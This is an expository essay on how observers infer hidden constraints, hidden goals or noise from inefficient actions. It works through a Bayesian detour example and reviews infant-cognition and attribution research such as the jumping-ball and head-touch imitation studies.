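# Explaining inefficient actions by hidden constraints, hidden goals or noise

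## What makes an action look wasteful, and three ways to explain it

Action understanding is the ability to work out what people want and believe from what they do. Psychologists study it in infants and adults, and computer scientists try to reproduce it in machines that learn by watching people. Both usually assume that people pursue their goals fairly directly. An action that looks wasteful doesn't fit this assumption, so either the observer has missed something or the person has chosen badly.

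*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with such a case, in which a woman walking down a street pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her destination. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished an errand that no observer knew about, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next thing. Another explanation, which the paper doesn't list, is that a police cordon blocks the street ahead where the observer can't see it.

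The woman is the actor, and the person, robot or computer model that watches and tries to explain her action is the observer. The cordon is a *hidden constraint*, an obstacle, rule or limit on the actor's options that the observer cannot see. The letter is a *hidden goal*, something the actor wants that the observer had not included among her possible aims. A change of mind also counts as a hidden goal, since the observer had not included the new destination either. If she is just erratic, the explanation is *noise*, a random departure from the best action that is unrelated to what she wants. The explanations account for the same evidence, so an observer who walks round the corner and finds the cordon has much less reason to still believe in the letter. Statisticians call this explaining away.

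### Efficiency depends on the goal and the situation

An action is inefficient if it takes more time or effort than another action that would, as far as the observer can see, reach the same goal. The woman's run is not wasteful in itself, because it could be her best option if she had a different goal or the street were different.

Infants seem to grasp this before they can talk. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes experiments in which infants watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. After the infants had grown used to the scene, the experimenters removed the obstacle. Nine- and twelve-month-olds then looked longer when the ball made the same jump than when it went straight across, which in such studies is a sign that the event was unexpected. In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the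 start, so the jump never served a purpose, and the infants' looking times gave no sign that they saw it as a means to an end.

Gergely and Csibra call this way of reading behaviour the teleological stance in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003). It relates an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation, which fit together when the action is the most efficient way to reach the goal under those constraints. An observer who knows any two can therefore infer the third. Csibra gives the example of a wine bottle. Someone who wants the wine and has a corked bottle will presumably use a corkscrew. Someone drilling a corkscrew into a cork presumably wants the wine. If someone who wants the wine starts drilling a corkscrew into a bottle whose neck is out of view, there is presumably a cork in it.

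An action looks inefficient when it does not fit the goal and situation that the observer has assumed. The observer can explain it by supposing a hidden constraint in the situation or a different goal. The observer can also stop assuming that this particular action was efficient and attribute the mismatch to noise in the actor's behavior.

In philosophy, the expectation that actors are efficient goes back to Daniel Dennett's principle of rationality: actors tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given what they believe. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), an observer treats the actor as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality "and revises downward as circumstances dictate".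 *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the order of these revisions. When a prediction fails, people first suppose that the actor did not hear or see something, or that it weighs its goals differently, and only then doubt its rationality.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks people don't follow this order. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change, people first assume that he is not yet very good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. But Stich allows that Dennett's order holds for blunders an observer cannot imagine making. Suppose a factory employee whose job is to call an evacuation when a red light flashes sees the light, is paying attention, remembers the instruction and does nothing. In that case people do look for a sinister motive. Stich's position is the more convincing, and his two cases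 suggest that no single order of revision is right. What the observer should suspect first depends on how common that kind of slip is for that kind of person.

### Where the borders blur

Suppose a deep puddle across the pavement turned the woman back. A wall would have made it impossible to go on, while the puddle only made it unpleasant. As long as she minds wading more than taking the detour, her path is the same in both cases. If there were a fire behind her, she would wade through the puddle, but she still couldn't go through a wall. Rules fall somewhere between the two, since one driver treats a fine as a price and another treats it as a prohibition. The puddle is also hard to distinguish from a hidden goal, because "she found the way flooded" and "she wanted dry shoes" describe the same walk.

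A false belief is harder to classify. Say a friend has mistakenly told the woman that the street is closed. Her detour would be efficient if the street were closed, but it is pointless because the street is open. Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that a purely reality-based reading of action fails to explain false belief and pretence. In such cases, a child can keep assuming that the actor is rational only by supposing that the actor has in mind a fictional state of affairs in which the action makes sense. For predicting the woman's path, her belief works like a hidden constraint. But because the belief is mistaken, and she would drop the detour if she knew the street was open, it counts here as a *systematic error*, a patterned departure from the best action.

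Carruthers (2025) argues in *Illusions of Intentionality* that philosophers have neglected the many actions that people do not choose based on beliefs and desires: habitual, speeded and skilled actions, and those caused directly by emotion. In his view, people still explain these actions by reasons, readily and without noticing, even when the actions are their own. If he is right, observers will tend to attribute hidden goals to actions that have none. For example, a woman who bolts at a loud bang may have had no errand or plan, but her flight is not strictly noise either, since she would probably bolt again at the next bang.

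People also make some movements for their own sake. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed adults an animated character called Tim who jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again and slid to the other side. One group saw coloured balls and boxes in the scene, so that Tim appeared to be sorting the balls by colour, and all 26 said he intended to sort them. Another group of 102 saw the same movements in empty space. Fifty said that Tim meant to make the movements themselves, and 33 gave an outside purpose, such as reaching for something overhead or trying to see over an obstacle. Only two said he had no intention. In a second experiment, a mechanical object pushed the character along the same path while he slept, and none of the 30 observers thought the movements were his goal.

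People infer the hidden goal "he just wanted to move like that" when an action is plainly deliberate and serves no other goal they can think of. This explanation is dangerously easy to give, because any path perfectly fulfils the wish to follow it. Schachner and Carey point out that a person might want to make so many different movements that each particular one is improbable beforehand, so an observer should prefer a specific goal outside the movement itself if it fits equally well.

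### The vocabulary of planning and inference

To calculate such judgements, researchers first need to describe the actor's problem. Most use a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and the rewards or penalties along the way. In Baker and colleagues' golf example, the state covers the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, and where the ball will land is uncertain. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything that affects what happens next, so the state includes where the ball lies but not how it got there.

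A *reward function* assigns each state or action a number for how much the actor wants it. In ordinary golf, every stroke counts as minus one, but a player who cares mostly about hitting spectacular drives has a different reward function on the same course. A *policy* gives the actor's choice in every state, or the probability of each choice. For example, "from sand, always take the wedge" is part of a golfer's policy. The *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including any errors it makes.

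Suppose a golfer knocks the ball sideways instead of towards the hole. A tree root behind the ball may rule out a full swing, which is a constraint on the available actions. The golfer may have a bet on hitting a particular tree, in which case the observer has assumed the wrong reward function. Or the golfer may have mishit the ball, which is an error in the planner.

Choosing between explanations requires Bayes' rule. Suppose a bakery and a bus stop both lie behind the woman in the street, and that 80% of the people who turn round there are going to the bakery and 20% to the bus. These figures are the *prior*, the probability of each explanation before the observer sees whether she runs. Suppose also that 90% of people going for the bus run, compared with 10% of those going to the bakery. These are the *likelihoods*, the probability of the observed action under each explanation. The woman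 runs. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the bus and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the bakery. Dividing each by their sum gives the *posterior*, the probability of each explanation after the observation, which is about 69% for the bus.

The likelihoods in this example came from counting runners. Nobody has counts for most of what people do, and *inverse planning* is a way round that. The observer takes a model of planning, runs it forward for each candidate goal to see how probable the observed actions would be, and then applies Bayes' rule to work back to the goal. Baker and colleagues write it as

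P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

where the vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The environment stands on the "given" side throughout, so the observer is taking the situation as known. That suited their experiments, in which every wall of the maze was in plain view. An observer who suspects a hidden constraint has to treat part of the environment as unknown too, and the number of possible explanations grows accordingly.

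The same action can fit many goals. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, imagine a friend pouring water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and perhaps nothing about the pouring shows which. An observer can rule out some of these goals only by making further assumptions, and Csibra and Gergely rely on the assumption that the action is efficient. They also warn that an observer who knows too little about the constraints on the actor may infer the wrong goal, a warning that applies to every method of this kind.

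One piece is still missing. If the model actor always took the best action, every detour would have probability zero, and a single stray step could eliminate the true goal. Baker and colleagues therefore let the actor choose imperfectly, by what they call a softmax function and others call the Boltzmann model:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the value of option a, including what the actor can expect afterwards, and the sum in the denominator runs over every available option b. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the actor takes the better option. If one of two options is better by one unit of value, the actor picks it half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. An actor who chooses by this rule is *Boltzmann-rational*. Such an actor can make errors, but large errors are much rarer than small ones. At β = 1, the odds against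 taking an option that is worse by ten units are about 22,000 to one. The formula gives wading through the puddle a very small probability, but it leaves walking through the wall out of the sum because that option isn't available.

### Why a helper needs the right explanation

A wrong explanation may do little harm to a bystander who only wants to predict where the woman will go next. It matters more to someone who wants to help her, because each explanation calls for a different kind of help. The helper should remove an obstacle or find a way around it, support a goal once it is known, and correct a slip. Giving the wrong kind of help can be worse than giving none, as when a helper "corrects" something she meant to do.

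Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested whether 18-month-olds make these distinctions. An adult ran into trouble in ten tasks, each with a control in which much the same thing happened but wasn't a problem for him. In one task, he wanted to put magazines into a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors with his hands full; in the control, he bumped into the doors while trying to lift the magazines on top of the cabinet. In another, a book slipped off the stack he was building; in the control, he placed it beside the stack on purpose. In a third, he accidentally dropped a marker on the floor; in the control, he threw it there. In six of the ten tasks, the infants helped significantly more often when he had a real problem. They opened the cabinet, put the book on the stack and handed back the marker. They gave 84% of their help in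 the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or said anything.

Three young chimpanzees took versions of the same tests. They reliably fetched things that a familiar human was reaching for, but did not reliably help with obstacles, wrong results or wrong means. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes both the goal and the remedy easy to see. The comparison between species is weak because there were only three chimpanzees, all raised by humans. Still, the pattern across tasks fits the idea that willingness to help is of limited use unless the helper understands what has gone wrong.

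A false belief calls for yet another remedy, because there is no obstacle to move. Warneken (2015) describes a study in which an adult was mistaken about where an object was, and 18-month-olds directed her to the right place before she searched the wrong one. Csibra and Gergely saw this kind of intervention as a large practical benefit of thinking about other minds. Someone who can think of the woman as misinformed can tell her that the street is open. Someone who explains actions only by the real situation would have to change that situation to change what she does, for instance by standing in her way.

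## A worked calculation of how the three explanations compete

A woman walks to work. The direct route takes 5 minutes and the detour takes 9, and each minute lowers her utility by one unit. An observer who knows both routes sees her take the detour.

To work out why, the observer must start with a probability for each explanation. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that a wall the observer can't see blocks the direct route. Suppose also that the woman is one of three types of walker. With probability 0.90 she is ordinary and chooses with β = 1. With probability 0.05 she also has β = 1 but has an errand on the detour worth 6 units to her. With probability 0.05 she is very noisy, with β = 0.1. The wall is equally likely to be there for all three types. These numbers are invented, but an observer who reasons this way needs some numbers for each of them.

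### One detour

If there is no wall, the Boltzmann formula gives the chance that each type takes the detour. For an ordinary walker the detour is 4 units worse than the direct route, so the chance is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018. For the walker with an errand, the detour's net cost falls to 3, which is 2 units better than the direct route, so the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.881. For the noisy walker the detour is again 4 units worse, but β shrinks the difference to 0.4, so the chance is 1/(1 + e^0.4), or 0.401. If there is a wall, the detour is the only route, so all three types take it with probability 1.

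| Wall? | Walker | Prior | Chance of detour | Prior × chance | After one detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ordinary | 0.0450 | 1 | 0.0450 | 0.356 |
| Yes | Errand | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.020 |
| Yes | Very noisy | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.020 |
| No | Ordinary | 0.8550 | 0.018 | 0.0154 | 0.122 |
| No | Errand | 0.0475 | 0.881 | 0.0418 | 0.331 |
| No | Very noisy | 0.0475 | 0.401 | 0.0191 | 0.151 |

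The last column divides each product by their total, 0.1263. Adding up the rows that contain each explanation gives 0.40 for the wall, 0.35 for the errand and 0.17 for the noisy walker. All three started at 0.05, so this ranking comes entirely from how well each one predicts a detour.

The three results add up to 0.92. They need not add up to 1, because a walker who has an errand and also faces a wall counts towards two of them, and because they leave out the ordinary walker who had a clear street and went the long way by chance. An ordinary walker does this less than once in fifty walks, but ordinary walkers are so common that this possibility still has a probability of 0.12. It is also noise, so the chance that the street was clear and the detour was random is 0.27, counting both kinds of walker.

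### Explaining away

Now the observer walks to the corner and looks.

| | Before the walk | After the detour | Wall seen | Clear street seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Errand | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Very noisy | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Given that there is a wall, the probabilities that she has an errand and that she is a noisy walker both return to their prior value of exactly 0.05. The wall would have forced any walker onto the detour, so her taking it is not evidence for either explanation, though she may still have an errand there.

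If the street is clear, the probability of the errand rises to 0.55 and that of the noisy walker to 0.25, because something must still explain the detour and there is one fewer possible cause. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) call this reverse effect augmentation in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*.

Learning about the walker also lowers the probability of a wall, but not all the way back to its starting value. If the woman mentions her errand, the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.056. This is slightly above the starting value because a walker with an errand still takes the direct route 12% of the time when she can. If the observer learns instead that she is very noisy, the probability falls only to 0.12, because noise explains the detour less well than an errand does.

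This calculation assumes that walls and errands occur independently. But a street market might block the direct route and also have stalls along the detour, creating both an obstacle and a reason to go the long way. Finding the obstacle would then be much weaker evidence against the errand, and could even be evidence for it.

### Three detours

Suppose the same woman takes the detour on three mornings, and that any wall or errand lasts throughout. With a clear street, the chance of three detours is the cube of the chance of one, which is 0.68 for the walker with an errand, 0.065 for the noisy walker and about six in a million for the ordinary one. A wall still makes the detours certain. After the third morning, the probability of a wall is 0.58, that of an errand without a wall is 0.38, and that of a noisy walker without a wall is 0.04. These cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add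 up to 1, apart from rounding and the tiny remainder for the ordinary walker.

Repetition counts against noise because a noisy walker chooses afresh every morning. She would probably have gone direct at least once in three days. Each extra detour multiplies the odds of an errand over noise by 0.881/0.401, or about 2.2, and after three detours those odds are more than ten to one. This argument works only against random error. A woman who always turns left out of habit would repeat her detour as faithfully as one with an errand. (Three detours by three different people would be different evidence again, since they could share a wall but would each need their own errand.)

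A wall and an errand are harder to tell apart, because both predict that she will keep taking the detour. The wall slowly becomes more probable with each detour, because a walker with an errand would be expected to skip the detour now and then. After ten detours in a row, the probability is 0.79 for the wall and 0.21 for the errand. But a single direct walk would rule out the wall. If she went straight to work on the fourth morning, the errand would be at 0.68 and the noisy walker at 0.32.

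### Leaving a hypothesis out

After one detour, an observer who never considered a wall assigns 0.55 to the errand and 0.25 to the noisy walker. An observer who found the street clear gets the same figures, because both calculations leave out the wall.

More evidence makes this worse. After three detours, the observer whose model has no walls is 91% sure of an errand. If there is a wall, the woman may well have no errand, in which case anyone who tries to help her with it will be wasting their time.

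A model that considers fewer explanations can make larger errors. The simplest model that Baker and colleagues tested gives the actor one fixed goal and no errands on the way, so it can explain a detour only by a low β. If we remove both the wall and the errand from the walking example, only noise can explain a detour there too. After one detour, the probability is then 0.55 that the woman is very noisy and 0.45 that she is ordinary and slipped. After three detours, the probability that she is very noisy rises to 0.998, even though she may be an ordinary person walking round a wall.

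This reduced model gave three detours in a row a probability of about 0.003 beforehand, compared with 0.086 for the full model. The low figure is a warning sign, but the posterior probabilities don't show it because Bayes' rule divides it out when comparing the explanations in the model. An observer has to check it separately, and even then it only suggests that something is missing. As MacKay (2003) writes in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, "Bayes does not tell you how to invent models".

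### How fragile the ranking is

After one detour, the wall was the most probable explanation, with a probability of 0.40 against 0.35 for the errand. If the wall's prior had been 0.04 instead of 0.05, the errand would have ranked first, with 0.38 against 0.34. Nobody knows the frequency of unseen walls to within one percentage point, so the observer should put little weight on this ranking. At a prior of 0.01, the wall's probability falls to 0.11, the lowest of the three.

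The observer might get a better prior from the circumstances. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, imagine a student, Harold, who walks across campus to a library and finds it locked. He probably thought it was open. But he might have been almost certain that it was closed and needed a book so badly that he came anyway. The second explanation is more plausible if he turns up at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. His behaviour is the same at both times, so the difference comes from what the observer knows about opening hours.

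The choice of β also matters, but mainly for the ordinary walker. Halving her β to 0.5 raises her chance of taking the detour on a clear street from 2% to 12%. Most walkers are ordinary, so the most probable explanation of a single detour becomes that an ordinary walker took the long way on a clear street, at 0.48. The probability of a wall falls to 0.23 and that of an errand to 0.21. Making the noisy walker completely random (β = 0) changes each of the three totals by at most about 0.03.

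Seeing the detour repeated helps more with a wrong β than with a bad prior. After three detours, the probability of a wall is about 0.58 whether the ordinary walker has a β of 1 or 0.5, because even the less reliable walker would hardly ever detour by mistake three times in a row. But if the wall has a prior of 0.01, its probability after three detours is only 0.21, compared with 0.72 for the errand, because the two explanations predict the detours almost equally well.

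### Why an explanation that fits anything gains little

In each of these calculations, the odds between two explanations after the walk are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. MacKay shows that this rule contains a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The probabilities an explanation assigns to all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so an explanation that could accommodate many outcomes has a low likelihood whichever one occurs.

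MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The obvious rule is to add 4 each time, but a cubic formula with fractional coefficients produces the same four numbers and then continues with −19.9. MacKay gives the two families of rules equal priors. If the starting number and the step can each be any whole number from −50 to 50, the sequence has a probability of about 0.0001 under the "add a number" family. The cubic family has far more possible settings, and the sequence's probability under it is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The simpler family is therefore about forty million times more probable. The exact odds depend on the ranges MacKay chose, as he admits, but the cubic family is less probable because it could have produced so many other sequences.

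The same penalty applies to the noise explanation. There are eight possible sequences of direct walks and detours over three mornings. On a clear street, the noisy walker produces each sequence with a probability between 0.065 and 0.215, while the walker with an errand produces three detours with a probability of 0.68. Baker and colleagues note that a low β in their mazes similarly fits most paths moderately well but none closely.

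Hidden goals can be just as flexible, as Schachner and Carey pointed out about movements made for their own sake. Suppose the observer replaces the errand with the idea that the woman wanted to walk whatever sequence of routes she walked. The observer learned which sequence that was only by watching her, so the probability has to be spread over all eight possible sequences. If all eight were equally likely wishes, this explanation gave three detours a probability of only one in eight. With the same prior of 0.05, it ends up at about 0.10 without a wall, compared with 0.38 for the errand.

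People seem to reason in a similar way. *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* (Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols) reports two experiments in which people followed this pattern when they judged how probable and how good an explanation was, even though no one gave them the mathematics.

### Do people discount as much as they should?

Social psychologists described explaining away before they had this arithmetic for it. In 1972 Harold Kelley set out what became known as the discounting principle, which is that people give less weight to one possible cause of an action when another plausible cause is present. For example, a student's praise for a lecture is weaker evidence that the student enjoyed it if the lecturer is about to mark the student's essay.

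Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, review the research that followed and distinguish two effects that other writers often treat as one. They call the effect explaining away when the probability of the rival cause falls back to its starting value, and discounting when it falls below that value. Both occur in the walking example. Seeing the wall returns the probability that the walker is very noisy to 0.05. Learning of the errand reduces it to zero, but only because the calculation treats "has an errand" and "is very noisy" as mutually exclusive types. An observer who allowed for noisy people with errands would not rule out noise after learning of the errand.

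According to one review, psychologists have disagreed about whether people discount too little, too much or about the right amount. The right amount depends on how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, whether causes tend to occur together and how many there are. Most experiments leave participants to guess some of these, which makes it hard to call their answers wrong.

Cruz and colleagues avoided much of this problem by stating the numbers. They told 37 people about an island where three types of mosquito carry a fever. Each resident had a 70% chance of a bite from an infected mosquito of each type. A bite from Reb caused the fever 90% of the time, a bite from Mar 50% and a bite from the third type 10%, and nothing else caused it. The participants then read that someone had the fever and that a test had confirmed a bite from Mar, and judged whether this made a bite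 from Reb more likely, less likely or neither. On other trials, the test was for Reb and the question was about Mar, or the test ruled a bite out.

If the bites are independent, then by Bayes' rule a test that confirms one makes the other less likely. Only 35% of the answers said so, no better than guessing, and 57% said that nothing had changed. When the test ruled a bite out, 66% correctly said that the other had become more likely. But the first question was harder, because the probability should have fallen by less than 4 percentage points on average, whereas in the second it should have risen by 16. The fall was small because the fever and the bites were both common. Cruz and colleagues suggest that people fail to notice changes too small to matter to them. The experiment asked only about the direction of the change, so it can't show how far people's estimates fall short.

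In *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, Rehder and Waldmann taught 48 students that either of two independent causes could produce an effect, in stories about the economy, the weather or society, and asked for probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) reanalysed these answers in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*. When the effect was present, the students rated one cause only about 10 points less likely if the other was present than if it was absent. In the walking example, the probability of an errand is 50 points lower with a wall (0.05) than with a clear street (0.55). The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the students received no priors and the correct gap depends on what they assumed.

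The students' assumptions may be part of the reason. Dettki and colleagues gave the same problems to more than twenty language models, and most explained away more strongly than the students did. The models mostly treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient, while the students seemed to leave more room for causes the story had not mentioned. If an unmentioned cause might have produced the effect, ruling out one stated cause is weaker evidence for the other, so a smaller gap is correct. A person who reasons this way about the woman's detour will be less confident that she had an errand when the street turns out to be clear.

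People also appear to take a shortcut. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff described 24 everyday events, such as Susan giving $25 to cancer research, along with facts that might have contributed, such as that someone close to her had died of cancer or that she often gave to charity. Mentioning a second fact barely changed people's estimates of the probability that the first had contributed. But when people were told that one fact had definitely contributed, they lowered their estimates for the other by 0.12 on average. Shaklee and Fischhoff propose that people look for causes until they have enough to account for the event, and then ignore or dismiss the rest. An observer who does this will stop considering an errand after finding the wall, although the woman is exactly as likely to have one as she was before she left home.

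## Inferring an obstacle or rule that the observer cannot see

In the walking example, the observer's list of possible explanations already included a wall. In ordinary life, an observer has to think of that possibility unprompted, and infants seem able to do this by about their first birthday.

### The jump behind a screen

In *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003) adapted the animation of the jumping ball. Infants repeatedly saw one ball jump its way to another while a screen hid whether there was anything beneath it to jump over. The experimenters then removed the screen, revealing either an obstacle or empty space. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the empty space, and a difference of that size would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. Nine-month-olds showed no sign of expecting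 an obstacle.

Csibra points out that no law of physics requires an obstacle behind the screen. Empty ground there is surprising only to an observer who expects the ball to take an efficient route. Nine-month-olds have that expectation when they can see the whole scene, so their difficulty seems to be in inferring a part that is hidden.

The same paper reports a companion experiment with a hidden goal. A large ball followed a small one, went round a barrier when the small ball slipped through a gap, and then followed it off the screen. When the experimenters showed what happened next, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball passed the small one than if it caught it. Nine-month-olds failed again. Southgate and Csibra, in *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months*, suggest that younger infants might succeed with a three-dimensional display, which seems to make goals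 easier for them to recognise. This can't explain why they failed to infer the obstacle, because that animation was already three-dimensional. The other suggestion, that younger infants have too little experience of the event in question, could apply to both experiments.

Looking times leave it unclear when infants infer an obstacle. An infant might infer one while the screen is still up, or might notice that the jump made no sense only after seeing the bare ground. Southgate and Csibra discuss this problem for the chase. They also worried that infants in the earlier experiments, who saw the endings several times, could have learned from the first one or two. They therefore showed 32 infants one chase with one ending. When barriers made the large ball's detours necessary, infants looked for an average of 14.9 seconds if it stopped apart from the small ball and 8.4 seconds if it stopped beside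 it. Without the barriers, the same movements produced no reliable difference in looking time.

Southgate and Csibra think it unlikely that the infants worked out the goal only at the end, because they would have had to remember 20 seconds of unexplained movement in detail. This argument is good for the chase but weaker for the jump, which is short and easy to remember. The screen experiment shows that 12-month-olds connect a jump with an obstacle they have not seen, but not whether they had the obstacle in mind beforehand.

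Infants may also look longer at one ending because it is more interesting to watch. To test this, Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, repeated the chase experiment with a control group that saw the same endings after movements that were not a chase, and they found the original result again. Much broader evidence supports the general claim that infants expect actions to be efficient. Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, combined 15 papers covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Infants who had first seen an efficient actor looked longer at a later inefficient action by a little under half a standard deviation, while those who had first seen an inefficient actor showed no such difference. Wik also found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished, so the true effect is probably smaller.

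In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds watched a rectangle travel to a circle on the other side of a wall. One group saw it squeeze through a narrow gap when that was the only way through. These infants later expected it to take a longer but easier route once one was available. A second group saw it squeeze through even though it could have gone round the wall, and they expected it to keep squeezing. Gergely offers two explanations for the second group's expectation. The infants may have inferred a hidden goal, deciding that the rectangle liked squeezing or always took the shortest path. Or they may have inferred a hidden constraint, assuming that something they hadn't noticed made the easier route worse. The looking times fit both explanations.

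### Why did she use her head?

A well-known series of imitation experiments tests how infants use a constraint once they have found one. In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light box by leaning forward and touching it with the forehead. A week later, 67% of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) suspected that the infants had noticed the adult's free hands. In their version, the adult pretended to be cold, put on a blanket, and either held it closed with both hands or left her hands free on the table. Gergely reports that 69% of the infants copied the head touch when her hands were free, but only 21% did when she was holding the blanket. Every infant pressed the light by hand at least once, always before trying the head, so none of them had overlooked the easier method.

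Gergely proposes that when the blanket occupies the woman's hands, infants take this as her reason for using her head. Their own hands are free, so they have no reason to copy her. When the woman's hands are free, infants suppose that using the head must have some advantage and try it to find out. The blanket is visible, so that condition tests whether infants can use a constraint to explain an odd action. Only the free-hands condition gives them something hidden to infer, and the experiment does not show whether they imagine an obstacle to using the hands or a benefit of using the head.

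Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar pattern with a toy dog that entered a house by the chimney. Thirteen of 16 infants copied the chimney route if the door had been open during the demonstration, compared with 7 of 16 if it had been locked. But the difference appeared mainly on the second attempt, and the two groups did not differ reliably on the first.

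Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, propose a simpler explanation, that the strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head. They first reproduced the original result. Then they had the experimenter wear the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, in which she kicked a ball to the infant because she couldn't use her hands. This should have made the constraint more obvious, so if infants reason about constraints, fewer should have copied the head touch. Instead, 73% copied it, about as many as when her hands were free.

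Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no difference between the free-hands and covered-hands conditions in 63 children.

| Study | Average age | Copied when the adult had a choice | Copied when she had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely | 14 months | 69% | 21% |
| Schwier and colleagues | 12 months | 81% | 44% |
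| Beisert and colleagues, original procedure | 14 months | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, infants used to the blanket | 14 months | not tested | 73% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 13 and 17 months | 46% | 46% |

With 26 children in one condition and 37 in the other, chance alone could move the gap in the last row by about 25 percentage points either way. The result is therefore inconsistent with a gap as large as the original 48 points, but not with a small one. Unlike in the original study, the experimenter did not shiver or say she was cold, so the children may have been unsure why she needed the blanket.

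Others have proposed that infants, who put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, may find the movement easier to copy from an adult who does the same. In line with this, Heimann and colleagues recount that Paulus and colleagues found frequent copying when the adult's hands rested on two balls on the table, even though the hands were occupied. But posture cannot explain why infants who were used to the blanket copied so often, and Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that the results of Paulus and colleagues have other explanations.

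Versions of the experiment without a blanket support Gergely's account better. In an earlier experiment by Zmyj and colleagues, 12-month-olds took the constraint into account when the adult's hands were tied to the table, but not when they were only covered. *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds* used videos in which tape lay across the table whether or not it held the adult's hands, so the two scenes looked more alike. The infants' brain activity while watching a head touch still depended on whether the tape held the adult's hands.

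Copying also depends on things unrelated to constraints. In a replication by Király and colleagues, infants copied selectively when the adult spoke to and looked at them, and much less selectively when they saw the action incidentally. Altınok, Király and Gergely report in *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members* that 14-month-olds preferred to copy adults who spoke their own language. Infants may therefore copy an odd action to learn how their group does things. The screen experiment is better evidence that infants infer constraints, because it doesn't require them to copy anyone.

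### Adults see less waste and blame the person more

Adults may lose some of the evidence for a hidden obstacle before they start to reason about it, because they remember a needlessly curved reach as straighter than it was. Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual teleology*, showed people a hand reaching for an object, sometimes with an obstacle in between. The hand vanished partway, and the viewers indicated where they had last seen it. When the hand had arced over empty space, they placed it too low, closer to the straight path. When it had headed straight for an obstacle, they placed it too high, as if it had begun to clear the obstacle.

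Much older research suggests that adults also give too little weight to constraints they know about. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Jones and Harris asked people to judge a student's opinion of Fidel Castro from an essay the student had written. Even when readers knew that the student had been told which side to take, they thought the writer of a pro-Castro essay was more favourable to Castro than the writer of an anti-Castro one. Lee Ross later used the term "fundamental attribution error" for this tendency to explain behaviour too much by what a person is like and too little by the situation. If people underrate an instruction they know about, they probably consider hidden instructions too rarely.

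Walker, Smith and Vul (2015) reply in *The fundamental attribution error is rational in an uncertain world* that some of this is what Bayes' rule requires when observers don't know how strongly the situation influences behaviour. Suppose half of all students support Castro, and every supporter who is told to write a favourable essay writes a convincing one. If every opponent would do the same, the essay is no evidence of the writer's opinion, and the probability of support stays at 50%. If a fifth of opponents would refuse or write something visibly half-hearted, a convincing essay raises the probability to 56%. If half of them would, it rises to 67%. An observer who thinks it equally likely that all opponents would comply or that only 60% would should use the average, 80%, which again gives 56%.

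This reply justifies some inference about the writer, but not necessarily as much as people make. To show that readers in such an experiment infer too much, a researcher would need to know how many opponents would comply. The reply may also help to explain why one-year-olds seem to be good at something adults do badly. The effect of a wall is certain because it stops everyone, whereas only some people follow an instruction.

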